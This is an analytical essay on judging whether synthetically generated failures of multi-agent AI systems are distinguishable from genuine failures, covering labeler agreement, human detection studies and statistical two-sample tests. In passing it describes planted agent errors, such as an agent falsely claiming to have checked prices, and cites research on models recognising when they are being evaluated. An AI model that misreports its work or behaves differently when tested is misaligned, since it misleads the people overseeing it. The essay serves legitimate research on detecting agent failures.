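Careful labelers would also produce a kappa near 0 if all the synthetic failures were equally convincing, because nothing would distinguish the failures they accepted from the ones they rejected. But this level of agreement adds no evidence beyond the 82% acceptance rate, which means little without the same labelers' rate for genuine failures. If they also accepted 82% of the genuine failures, they treated the two sources alike, whereas a rate of 97% would show that they noticed a difference.

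James recommends reporting both an agreement coefficient and how labelers' answers vary. For an authenticity test, researchers can publish the full distribution of votes for each source. The next table shows an invented study in which five labelers judged 100 trajectories from each source.

| Labelers answering "genuine" | Genuine trajectories | Synthetic trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 38 |
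| 4 | 35 | 33 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |

All five labelers rejected eight synthetic trajectories and no genuine ones. The generator therefore probably makes a recognizable mistake in about 8% of its output, and the researchers can look for it in those eight logs. The generator looks good on the two overall measures, with a balanced accuracy of 52.8% and 91% of the synthetic trajectories fooling at least two labelers.

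### Agreement about the error

Labelers can agree about what went wrong in a trajectory without knowing where the error came from. In the aquarium run, anyone who compares the price page with the searcher's message can see that the searcher reported weekday prices, but not whether the searcher made the mistake or a researcher edited the message. Agreement about the error is evidence of label fidelity, which matters because a detector trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers.

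Kong and colleagues checked the labels in AEGIS, their set of synthetic failures. They planted errors of 14 types from MAST, a classification other researchers developed from more than 150 genuine failed runs. Three experts read 100 of the synthetic trajectories without seeing the labels and chose the type that best described each failure's root cause. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.85. Kong and colleagues then treated the planted label as a fourth annotator, and its average kappa with the experts was 0.81.

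The 14 error types are about equally common in AEGIS, so chance agreement is around 7%. A kappa of 0.81 therefore means that an expert chose the planted type about 82% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 86% of the time. This is good evidence that experts can recognize the types of error Kong and colleagues meant to plant.

But the check has gaps. AEGIS trajectories contain 2.6 planted errors on average, while the experts named only one root cause per trajectory. The paper doesn't explain how Kong and colleagues compared one answer with several labels. The experts also didn't identify the agent responsible, which is half of what a detector trained on AEGIS has to predict.

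More importantly, the experts saw no genuine failures, and nobody asked them whether the failures they saw were synthetic. A generator that produces obvious errors could therefore do well on this check. If an agent announces that it will now skip the verification step, every expert will choose the planted error type, but they could also tell that the error was planted. A subtler error might look more authentic but produce less agreement about its type.

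Li and colleagues found lower agreement for ATBench, their collection of simulated agent runs. Three graduate students each labeled the same 50 unsafe runs along three dimensions. Their answers matched the dataset's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and 84.7% for the harm it caused, but only 67.3% of the time (101 of 150 answers) for what the agent did wrong (the failure mode). Li and colleagues call this inter-annotator agreement, but they compared each student's answers with the final labels, not with the other students' answers.

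They attribute the lower figure to failure modes with similar definitions. The log of the aquarium run, for example, contains both a misread table and a false claim to have checked the prices, and one person might record the first while another records the second.

Li and colleagues had audited the whole dataset before this study. Their reviewers changed 67 failure-mode labels among the 497 unsafe trajectories, or about 13%. The students later disagreed with the corrected labels 33% of the time. Only the reviewers saw an existing label, which may explain much of the gap. People who check a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. Researchers testing label fidelity should therefore hide the planted label, as Kong and colleagues did.

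### How much experts agree about genuine failures

Labelers can disagree about an error without any of them being wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a genuine failure can have several reasonable explanations. Three experts independently annotated the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench. Each marked every step they considered responsible for a failure and explained what the agent should have done instead.

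| Experts who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

On average, two experts disagreed about 56% of these steps. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code. They disagree about whether starting with code is a mistake, even though neither is careless.

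Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the task was set up and how agreement was measured. The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on which view to take, and the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. An expert who marks every flaw will disagree with one who marks only the most serious, even if they understand the failure in the same way. The percentages also leave out the steps that nobody marked, on which the experts agreed.

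If genuine failures are often ambiguous, unusually high agreement between labelers could be a sign that a dataset is synthetic, because a planted error may be the only mistake in a run.

It's unclear from the published figures whether this happens. Kong and colleagues note that MAST's developers reached a kappa of 0.88 on genuine failures, slightly higher than the 0.85 for AEGIS with the same 14 types. Labelers also agree more easily when choosing one type from a fixed list than when marking any number of steps in a log. They agree even more on simpler questions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed in 89% to 99% of cases on whether an agent had completed its task.

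The way researchers collect labels can also raise agreement. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 on genuine failures of coding agents, but both had started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a kappa of 0.91 for the decisive step in failures from one benchmark, but the researchers had first dropped every trajectory on which all three annotators chose different steps.

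A fair comparison would have the same experts label errors in a mixture of genuine and synthetic failures, using the same instructions and without knowing the source. If agreement between the experts (kappa) were 0.85 for the synthetic failures and 0.60 for the genuine ones, the synthetic failures would have clearer causes, even if the experts couldn't identify the source of any trajectory.

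## Who judges, what they are shown, and which genuine failures they compare

A score near 50% describes how particular people did with particular logs. Even in a large study with unbiased labelers, other people might have noticed a difference that these labelers missed. The same labelers might have noticed it in shorter logs, or if the genuine failures used for comparison had been better chosen. Researchers have to address these possibilities before they can conclude that synthetic and genuine failures are indistinguishable.

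### Readers with and without practice

Research on machine-written text shows how much the results depend on who is judging. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) recruited 780 people online and gave them no training. Each read five stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by one of two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 or the newer GPT-3. They identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3.

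In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result with GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Nine people each read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o.

| Readers | AI articles recognized | Human articles called AI | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing | 56.7% | about 52% | 52% |
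| Five who often did | 92.7% | 3.3% | 95% |

If Russell and colleagues had hired only the first group, they would have found near-chance accuracy, even though the second group's majority vote classified the same articles without error. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, at 4.03 versus 4.39 on a five-point scale. The first group took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the second knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

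The five skilled readers received no training or feedback. One of them, who edited AI-generated text every day, had stood out in an initial test. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the first reader's score.

Skill at recognizing one model's writing doesn't always carry over to another's, though. The same five people judged four more batches of articles, and one of them went from recognizing 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles to 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model. This reader recognized none of the o1-pro articles written to avoid typical signs of AI, with a balanced accuracy of 48% on that batch. The other four recognized between 87% and 100% of the same articles.

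This expertise doesn't transfer directly to agent failures, because genuine failures are machine-written too. Knowing which words AI models overuse won't help much if both kinds of log are full of them. Knowing how a particular system normally behaves should help more, for instance how its planner phrases requests and what it does when a page fails to load. People who debug that system professionally would be good judges to recruit. If one of them scores well, then repeats the result on new trajectories, synthetic and genuine failures differ, even if the group's average is near 50%.

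### Feedback, pay and fatigue

Labelers can also get better during a study. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who got no feedback until the end were right 55.4% of the time, and those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1%. Without feedback, a few people were consistently wrong, and participants were right less than half the time when they felt most certain. These patterns disappeared with feedback, presumably because people stopped using cues that kept failing.

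Shorter training helps less. Clark and colleagues separately tested written advice, three practice texts with explanations, and three practice pairs. Accuracy at telling GPT-3 text from human writing rose to between 52% and 55%, and only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference.

Seventeen practice logs at 27 minutes each would take a labeler nearly eight hours. Researchers could reduce this time by using shorter logs, as long as they come from the same generator and don't appear in the test. Practice makes the test harder for the generator to pass, but it also makes labelers a better stand-in for a detector, which may train on thousands of these logs.

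The evidence on paying for correct answers is mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not improve raters' overall results. Raters without AI assistance did better with the bonus on the harder items, which an AI model had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but the difference was barely significant. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) reports that incentives help people spot visual misinformation. Some of its participants could earn $1 for each news post they judged correctly. Neither study asked people to tell synthetic items from genuine ones. A bonus might matter more for agent logs, where a careful answer takes much longer than a careless one.

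Labelers also get tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people whether news fragments came from a person or a machine. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called fragments fake. These turning points are rough because three quarters of participants read 22 fragments or fewer and the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments, but also 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270. Still, 30 agent logs would take over 13 hours to read, so researchers should spread them over several days and randomize their order.

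Loth and colleagues also conclude that people can't distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves roughly 46 judgments of human writing for comparison.

### Long logs and unremarkable steps

A skilled and motivated labeler can still miss an altered step in a long log. Yu and colleagues report that 17% of the trajectories in Who&When exceed 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words of ordinary English. Reading that much at 240 words per minute would take 100 minutes, so labelers who spend about 25 minutes on such a log have to skim.

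A labeler who skims can miss a flaw even if it appears in every synthetic trajectory. Suppose each one contains a contradiction between two distant steps, and the labeler reads a random quarter of the steps closely. The labeler sees both halves of the contradiction in 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of the synthetic trajectories. If they guess on everything else, they get 53.1% of the synthetic trajectories and 50% of the genuine ones right, for a balanced accuracy of about 52%.

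Careful reading may not be enough either, because the step where a run goes wrong can look harmless. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) located failures by restoring a coding agent's failed runs to their state after a given step and letting the agent continue from there many times. The prefix value is the share of these continuations that succeed. In one run, it fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32 at step 6, when the agent ran a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Four AI models that read the log put the first mistake at step 17 or step 49.

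A person with a software engineering background read 40 of these logs, 30 from failed runs and 10 from successful ones, without knowing which was which. The reader found a mistake in only one of the successful runs, but found none in seven of the failed ones. For the other 23 failed runs, Shen and colleagues compared the step the reader had marked with the step where the agent's chance of success dropped most.

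| Where the marked step fell | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 3 |
| At the largest drop | 2 |
| After it, while the agent might still have recovered | 8 |
| After the agent's chance had fallen below 15% for good | 10 |

Shen and colleagues also measured the chance of success just before and after ten of the marked steps and found no drop at five of them. In total, 19 of the 23 marks came after the largest drop or at a step where the chance did not fall.

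The reader may have done better than these numbers suggest. In 30 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step was clearly decisive. When they simulated their own method, it found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. The study also had only one human reader, so we can't know how others would have done.

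The reader was looking for mistakes, but the same difficulty affects judgments about whether a failure is genuine. A labeler may decide by studying a failed test near the end of the log, when the generator's edit is 40 steps earlier. Researchers could avoid this by highlighting the recorded error in both synthetic and genuine trajectories before asking labelers to tell them apart. They could also ask labelers which step looks most suspicious. If labelers choose the planted step more often than chance, they have noticed something there, even if they call the trajectory genuine.

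### Crude fakes as a check on the labelers

Researchers can check whether a test can detect fakes by including positive controls, which are crude fakes that any attentive labeler should catch. For example, an agent might announce that it will now make a mistake, or a tool might return the weather when the agent asked for ticket prices. If labelers miss these, a score near 50% on the other synthetic failures is weak evidence that the generator's failures are realistic.

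With ten crude fakes, a reasonable pass mark is nine. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of reaching it, while someone who catches 95% of such fakes has a 91% chance. A labeler who calls everything synthetic would also pass, so researchers should check how often each labeler calls genuine failures synthetic. They should decide in advance on the pass mark and what to do about labelers who fail, and leave the crude fakes out of the main score.

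Crude fakes can also mislead labelers, who may see a few absurd logs, assume that all fakes are absurd, and accept everything else. It would help to keep crude fakes rare and to add subtler ones, such as a log in which a figure changes between two distant steps. The subtlest kind that labelers reliably catch then shows how sensitive the test is.

*PersonaForge* (2026) comes close to this design. Annotators read conversations between an AI agent and a real or simulated user, and judged whether the user was real. The simulated users came from the full system and two altered versions, one without a set of components called SOUL and one that the paper calls "forward-sampled". There were 16 transcripts of each kind, and the percentages are consistent with two judgments per transcript.

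| Source of the user | Judged real | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Real user | 75% | 24 of 32 |
| Full system | 72% | 23 of 32 |
| Without SOUL | 66% | 21 of 32 |
| Forward-sampled | 62% | 20 of 32 |

The paper gives an overall accuracy of 51.6%, which matches the 33 correct answers out of 64 for real users and the full system. By the same calculation, annotators would have been right 36 times out of 64 (56%) with the forward-sampled version, which is also compatible with guessing. The study can't show that the full system is especially realistic, because its annotators didn't reliably recognize the other versions either. *PersonaForge* treats the drop from 72% to 66% as evidence that SOUL makes users seem more real, but the drop is probably a difference of only two judgments. The altered versions may also have been convincing. Testing a much cruder simulator would have shown whether the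 annotators could recognize any fake.

GPT-2 served a similar purpose for Clark and colleagues. Their readers' 57.9% shows that the procedure could detect a weaker generator, though only just.

Attention checks are more common than crude fakes, but they test less. Milička and colleagues asked participants what three of the texts were about and excluded 33 of 291 people for wrong answers. A labeler of agent logs could pass a similar check by reading only the task and the final answer, without seeing the altered step.

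### Differences that have nothing to do with the error

People can sometimes tell very well where an agent log comes from. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Human readers and AI models judged whether transcripts came from a test of an AI model or from real use. The humans reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best model. Both did better on agent logs than on chats.

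But we can't tell from this score which differences the readers used, since tests and real use involve different tasks and different users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) isolated one such difference, using only AI models as judges. They took real sessions with six models and had each model judge whether the sessions were tests. Although all the sessions were real use, the model that produced a session explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, mainly because the models write in different styles. Every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The effect remained even after the judging models rewrote up to nine messages at the end of each session.

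If the genuine failures in an authenticity test come from one model and the synthetic failures from another, labelers who know the two models' styles could score 70% without noticing anything about the errors. Differences in agent framework, tasks or timestamp format could also reveal the source.

If researchers know that the synthetic and genuine logs differ in some visible way and labelers still score near 50%, the labelers have overlooked that difference and may have overlooked others. The known difference acts as an unplanned positive control, and the labelers have failed it. The score is therefore not more impressive just because the mismatch should have made the test harder for the generator to pass.

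### Cleaning the logs

Researchers can remove irrelevant differences by cleaning the logs, but they can easily remove too much. Milička and colleagues cut their texts to about 100 words, deleted formatting characters and standardized the quotation marks. This makes sense in a study of writing style, but the results apply only to short, cleaned texts. The test can't show whether people could usually recognize GPT-4o's writing by its formatting.

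Cleaning genuine records could remove differences that help judges spot synthetic ones. In *OSynth* (2026), professionals in meeting transcription compared excerpts from real and synthetic meetings. When they correctly identified a synthetic excerpt, they often noted that people rarely talked over each other, the agenda was spelled out too fully, or the topic changed too neatly. Editing interruptions out of the real transcripts would have removed the first cue. Similarly, deleting failed page loads and repeated tool calls from genuine agent logs could make them look more like generated ones.

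Showing only excerpts has a similar effect, because some traces are visible only across a whole log. In the same study, GPT-5.4 read 100 whole transcripts, half of them synthetic, and called 91 real and nine synthetic. All nine were synthetic, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, so at least some of the synthetic meetings were recognizable. *OSynth* nevertheless takes the model's overall accuracy of only 59% as consistent with an absence of obvious traces.

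A sensible rule is to run the same cleaning program on both kinds of log and to publish the synthetic dataset in its cleaned form. The test then covers the logs that other researchers will use. If they get the uncleaned version, their detectors may learn from traces that the labelers never saw.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison holds fixed whatever would have been the same if nobody had planted an error, and leaves everything else alone.

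| Feature | Hold it fixed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | Labelers could otherwise recognize the source by topic or difficulty |
| Agent framework, tools and prompts | Yes | They shape every step, including those before the error |
| Model that runs the agents | Yes | Labelers could recognize its style |
| Log format and cleaning | Yes | They depend on who saved the log |
| Rule for counting a run as failed | Yes | One set could otherwise include runs with correct answers |
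| Length | Only by using the same tasks and system | A planted error can itself make a run shorter or longer |
| Type and position of the error | No | The generator determines them |
| Wording and events around the error | No | They may contain the traces that the test is looking for |

If synthetic failures are shorter than genuine ones because they come from easier tasks, the difference in length is not evidence about the planted errors. But if they are shorter on the same tasks, the generator caused the difference, perhaps because an agent that was about to succeed finishes quickly after the edit. Choosing only genuine failures of the same length would hide that difference.

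Researchers may also match the type of error on purpose, to learn whether a planted misreading looks like a genuine one. This question is useful but narrower, so they should say that they matched error types.

The most direct way to get matched trajectories is to run the same system several times on each task. When it both succeeds and fails on a task, researchers can plant an error in one of the successes and compare the result with one of the failures. Shen and colleagues' main agent, for example, attempted 150 coding tasks eight times each and had both outcomes on 45 of them. It always solved 77 and never solved 28. A weaker agent had both outcomes on 71.

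However, these matched pairs leave out tasks that the agent never solves. The main agent failed about 380 of its 1,200 runs, and 224 of those failures (nearly 60%) were on the 28 tasks it never solved. A generator that edits successful runs has nothing to edit for these tasks, so a good result with matched pairs doesn't cover most of this agent's failures.

### Synthetic errors copied from the comparison set

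Some generators, such as CORRECT-Error's, start from genuine failures. If the same failures appear in the authenticity test, labelers compare the originals with adaptations of them. The adaptations may look more realistic than the generator's other output would beside failures that were not used to generate it. Labelers may also notice the same unusual mistake in two logs and conclude that one is a copy, a clue they would not have if the test left out the originals.

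The most obvious problem is copying. Clark and colleagues gave their models three sample texts to imitate, then replaced 11 generated stories that overlapped with a sample by more than 80%. Without this check, readers would have been judging human writing that the study counted as machine-generated.

Sometimes the overlap is intentional. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users for 109 coding tasks, each based on the recorded session of one real user. The simulator receives an analysis of what that person wanted and when they stepped in, which suits its purpose of replaying those sessions with new coding agents. But if readers couldn't tell the simulator from that user, this would only show that it can imitate someone whose messages it already has. It might do much worse at inventing a new user.

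To test whether a generator can produce realistic failures beyond the ones it starts from, researchers should give it only some of the genuine failures and keep the rest for the comparison. A random split of Who&When, for example, would probably put near-copies in both sets, because Yu and colleagues found that more than 80% of its failures had a close match elsewhere in the collection (a similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is identical). Some of that similarity may come from the format of the logs. To keep near-copies together, researchers should first group similar failures and then assign each whole group to one set.

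## Single trajectories and whole datasets

Suppose a generator outputs the same genuine failure a thousand times. Labelers who each compare one copy with other genuine failures score 50%, because the copy is genuine too. But anyone who opened the whole dataset would immediately see that every entry is the same.

A score near 50% on single trajectories can't show that a dataset matches genuine failures. Datasets also differ in how often each kind of error occurs and where in a run it tends to fall, and labelers who read one trajectory at a time can't see these patterns.

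### How small differences add up

Suppose agents misread a tool's result in 40% of genuine failures and 50% of synthetic ones, and the two sources are otherwise identical. A labeler who knows these rates can call every misreading synthetic and everything else genuine. They will be right about 50% of the synthetic failures and 60% of the genuine ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. If they get a whole batch from one source, they can count the misreadings and identify the source much more accurately.

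| Failures in the batch | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 500 | 99% |

Labelers in an authenticity test don't usually know the rates, so they would score 50% on single failures even with unlimited reading time.

The same is true of the error's position. Feng and colleagues tested methods that cut a failed run down to a stretch that should contain the decisive error 80% of the time. They used their synthetic failures and Who&When, where decisive errors mostly come early. Right filtering removes steps from the end of a run, and left filtering removes them from the start. The more steps a method removes, the better. These results use GPT-4o-mini to score the steps, and the synthetic runs all come from one multi-agent design.

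| Failures | Removed by right filtering | Removed by left filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 31% | 12% |
| Synthetic, mostly early errors | 64% | 10% |
| Synthetic, mostly late errors | 20% | 53% |
| Synthetic, errors at random steps | 27% | 18% |

Anyone who used the late errors to choose between the two methods would pick the worse one for Who&When, even if every synthetic run looked genuine.

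The mix of error types can be just as misleading. AEGIS has an even mix, but genuine failures are unlikely to be so evenly spread. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which sorts errors differently, a single class accounted for 42%. Kong and colleagues present the even mix in AEGIS as a strength because it keeps the dataset from favoring any one type, and it probably does help a detector learn about rare errors.

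In CORRECT-Error, the mix of errors depends on which human-labeled failures the matching step retrieves. If one labeled failure resembles hundreds of successful runs, its error could turn up hundreds of times, and Yu and colleagues' labelers had no way to notice the repetition.

### A test with game-theory problems

In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested whether datasets differed in a way that individual judges couldn't detect. They collected about 150 undergraduate game-theory problems from instructors at five American universities and had GPT-5 write over 100 with a short prompt and over 100 with a long one. The long prompt warned GPT-5 that an expert would try to identify its work.

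Another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reduced every problem to its content and rewrote it in a uniform style, so that evaluators couldn't rely on the wording. It also wrote all the solutions. The study used 90 problems of each kind.

The 67 evaluators were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each judged 40 problems, about half of them written by humans, and earned $0.50 per correct answer. One group saw long-prompt problems with solutions, another saw them without solutions, and a third saw short-prompt problems with solutions.

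On average, evaluators were right 50.9% of the time. The best scored 70% and the worst 30%, but the scores of 67 people guessing would typically range from 32% to 68%, so these results are no evidence that any individual could tell the sources apart.

Golub and colleagues then pooled all 2,680 answers in a randomization test:

1. Calculate the share of answers that were correct (50.9%).
2. Leave the answers alone, but shuffle the true labels, "human" and "GPT-5", among the problems.
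3. Calculate the share of answers that match the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 10,000 shuffles).
5. Count the shuffles that matched the answers at least as well as the true labels did. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If both sources produced the same distribution of problems, the true source labels should fit the answers no better than shuffled ones. Researchers don't have to specify what makes a problem look human. The test also accounts for several people judging the same problem, because it keeps all the answers about a problem together when it shuffles the labels.

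The p-value was 0.014. Golub and colleagues conclude that the two distributions differ and that evaluators could detect the difference collectively but not individually. They suggest that different people noticed signs in different problems.

### Why chance was 48.8%

The shuffled labels matched 48.8% of the answers on average, not 50%. Golub and colleagues don't explain this figure, but it follows from their other numbers. The three groups saw 450 distinct items in total, if a problem shown with its solution and the same problem shown without it count as two items. Humans wrote the problems in 180 of these, because the two groups that saw solutions shared the same 90 human problems but had different GPT-5 ones. The shuffled labels therefore marked 40% of the items as human. Evaluators answered "human" about 56% of the time, so the expected match is 0.40 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.44 = 48.8%.

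This makes the result look stronger than it is. The shared human problems went to more evaluators, so about half of the problems evaluators saw were by humans, not 40%. Someone who guessed "human" 56% of the time would have scored 0.50 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.44 = 50%. The evaluators beat that by 0.9 points rather than 2.1. If the shuffled scores had the same spread but centered on 50%, the p-value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.014. This is a rough estimate from the published figures, and rerunning the test on the raw answers would give a better one.

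The other results follow the same pattern.

| Answers included | Human and GPT-5 items | All answers | Medium or high confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, with solutions | 90 and 90 | 51.9% (p = 0.105) | 53.1% (p = 0.072) |
| Long prompt, without solutions | 90 and 90 | 50.3% (p = 0.404) | 50.0% (p = 0.515) |
| Long prompt, both groups | 180 and 180 | 51.1% (p = 0.140) | 51.5% (p = 0.165) |
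| Short prompt, with solutions | 90 and 90 | 50.3% (p = 0.488) | 53.7% (p = 0.086) |
| Both prompts, with solutions | 90 and 180 | 51.2% (p = 0.002) | 53.4% (p = 0.0006) |
| Everyone | 180 and 270 | 50.9% (p = 0.014) | 52.1% (p = 0.057) |

Every p-value below 0.05 comes from a row with unequal numbers of human and GPT-5 items. Pooling two groups with p-values of 0.105 and 0.488 shouldn't produce 0.002.

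Golub and colleagues also argue that the signal lies in the solutions, because accuracy was highest, at 53.4%, when evaluators saw solutions and felt fairly confident. This is the most promising result in the table. With the test centered on 50%, its p-value would be roughly 0.02, assuming that confident answers leaned toward "human" as much as the rest. But it is one of twelve tests, and it is only 3.4 points above the 50.0% for confident answers without solutions, a difference with a standard error of 2.7 points.

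Researchers using this test on synthetic failures can avoid the problem by calculating balanced accuracy in steps 1 and 3. Chance is then about 50%, regardless of the mix of items or which answer labelers favor.

### What nine measurements revealed

Golub and colleagues have better evidence that the datasets differ. They measured nine simple features of each problem, such as word count, number of equations and the share of numbers that were simple ones like 3 or 1/2. They trained a logistic regression to predict the source from these features and tested it on problems it hadn't seen. It classified 70.0% of the problems correctly in the long-prompt comparison and 66.7% in the short-prompt one, with 180 problems in each. Guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 tries.

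The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Human problems had 2.27 words of solution per word of problem, while GPT-5's had 1.96 with the short prompt and 1.66 with the long one, so instructors asked for more reasoning with less setup. This supports the idea that solutions matter, since nobody can judge the ratio from the problem alone. It also suggests that telling GPT-5 to avoid detection backfired.

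Golub and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the classifier's success, because it learned the traces of two particular prompts, and a different prompt or a filter could probably remove them. They suspect that human judgment, though weaker, would lose less accuracy as generators adapt. The traces can be specific to one prompt. For example, a high share of simple numbers indicated GPT-5 in the long-prompt comparison but a human in the short-prompt one.

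This warning matters most to someone who wants to catch AI-written exams next year. A published set of synthetic failures doesn't change, so any detector trained on it can learn the traces left by its prompts.

### The best any judge could do

There is a limit to how well any judge can separate two datasets one item at a time, and it depends only on the datasets. Let P be the distribution of genuine failures and Q the distribution of synthetic ones. A judge calls some set of trajectories, A, genuine. The judge is right about a share P(A) of the genuine failures and 1 − Q(A) of the synthetic ones, so:

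balanced accuracy = ½[1 + P(A) − Q(A)]

The best judge picks the set that makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible. That largest difference is the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Therefore:

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

In the example with misread results, the best set contains every failure without a misreading. It covers 60% of the genuine failures and 50% of the synthetic ones, so TV is 0.10 and the limit is 55%.

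Real judges may fall far short of the limit. If a judge's true balanced accuracy is a, TV must be at least |2a − 1|, but it could be much larger. (The absolute value covers judges who are consistently wrong.) For the long-prompt problems with solutions, evaluators' accuracy of about 52% suggests a TV of at least 0.04. That lower bound is correct but not useful, since the classifier's 70% suggests a TV of at least 0.40.

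Therefore, no judge's score can show that two datasets are close. Even an equivalence test with thousands of answers only shows that the labelers' accuracy was close to 50%. To conclude that the datasets are close, researchers would also need a reason to think that no other judge could do much better.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

One way to look for a better judge is to train one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the method, which for synthetic failures would work like this:

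1. Collect equal numbers of genuine and synthetic failures and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

Unlike most labelers, the classifier is trained on the correct answers, so it is unlikely to mistake a sign of a synthetic failure for a sign of a genuine one, or vice versa. Researchers can also examine the failures it classified most confidently to see which features revealed their origin.

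With few genuine failures, though, the test can easily miss a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for its power, where n is the size of the test set and ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%. For a 5% significance level:

power = Φ[(ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)]

Suppose researchers train a classifier to distinguish the 184 failures in Who&When from 184 synthetic ones, using half of the combined data for testing. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, they have an 86% chance of detecting a difference between the real and synthetic failures, but if it is 55%, the chance is 39%. Moving failures from the test set to the training set may improve the classifier, but leaves fewer to test it on.

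Accuracy also doesn't reflect the classifier's confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead. A classifier's odds that an item is genuine are proportional to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the item is under the genuine distribution than under the synthetic one. A test can combine these ratios across items, so that a confident correct prediction counts for more than an uncertain one.

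A classifier can also succeed for reasons unrelated to how realistic the data looks. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with generated ones pixel by pixel, their tests were almost always right, however good or bad the pictures looked, because the generators had left faint checkerboard patterns in every image. To compare how natural the images looked, they first converted them into features from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

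In agent logs, a file path or a leftover field name could do the same. If cleaning the logs cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99% to 58%, most of the difference it originally detected was unrelated to how agents fail.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. If some of the 17 runs that Zhu and colleagues generated for a task are in the training set and others are in the test set, the classifier may just recognize the task. All 17 runs therefore belong on the same side of the split.

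### AEGIS and the overlapping clouds

Kong and colleagues compared whole datasets, using trajectories from AEGIS and from two collections of genuine failures, Who&When and the data behind MAST, the error classification they had used. After removing timestamps, file paths and other formatting, they used a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each trajectory into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors.

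In two-dimensional plots of these vectors, the three datasets were thoroughly mixed. Kong and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all items, where a is an item's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. For genuine versus synthetic failures, it was 0.11. They conclude that the synthetic data "is not semantically separable from real-world failure data".

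Two groups can have a silhouette near 0 and still be easy to separate, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The model's vectors have 384 dimensions. As an example, two groups of points could follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, with one group shifted by 0.25 in each.

- Two points in the same group are typically √(2 × 384) = 27.7 apart.
- The shift adds 384 × 0.25² = 24 to the squared distance, so two points in different groups are typically √(768 + 24) = 28.1 apart.
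- The silhouette is therefore about (28.14 − 27.71) / 28.14 = 0.015.

In a plot of any two of these dimensions, the groups would look like one cloud. But we can tell them apart by adding up all 384 coordinates of each point and checking which group's average total is closer. The average totals are 0.25 × √384 = 4.9 standard deviations apart, so this rule is right Φ(2.45) = 99% of the time. It works because the shifts are all in the same direction and accumulate in the total, even though each dimension adds very little to the distance between points.

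The silhouette for AEGIS was about seven times higher than in this example. It is no evidence that the failures are inseparable, but it doesn't show that they are separable either, because real embeddings are not so neatly spread out. The genuine group also combined two rather different collections, which increases the distances within the group and lowers the silhouette.

Kong and colleagues' other measure was the distance between the datasets' centroids, or average vectors.

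| Comparison | Distance between centroids |
|---|---|
| AEGIS and one genuine collection | 0.521 |
| AEGIS and the other genuine collection | 0.398 |
| The two genuine collections | 0.490 |

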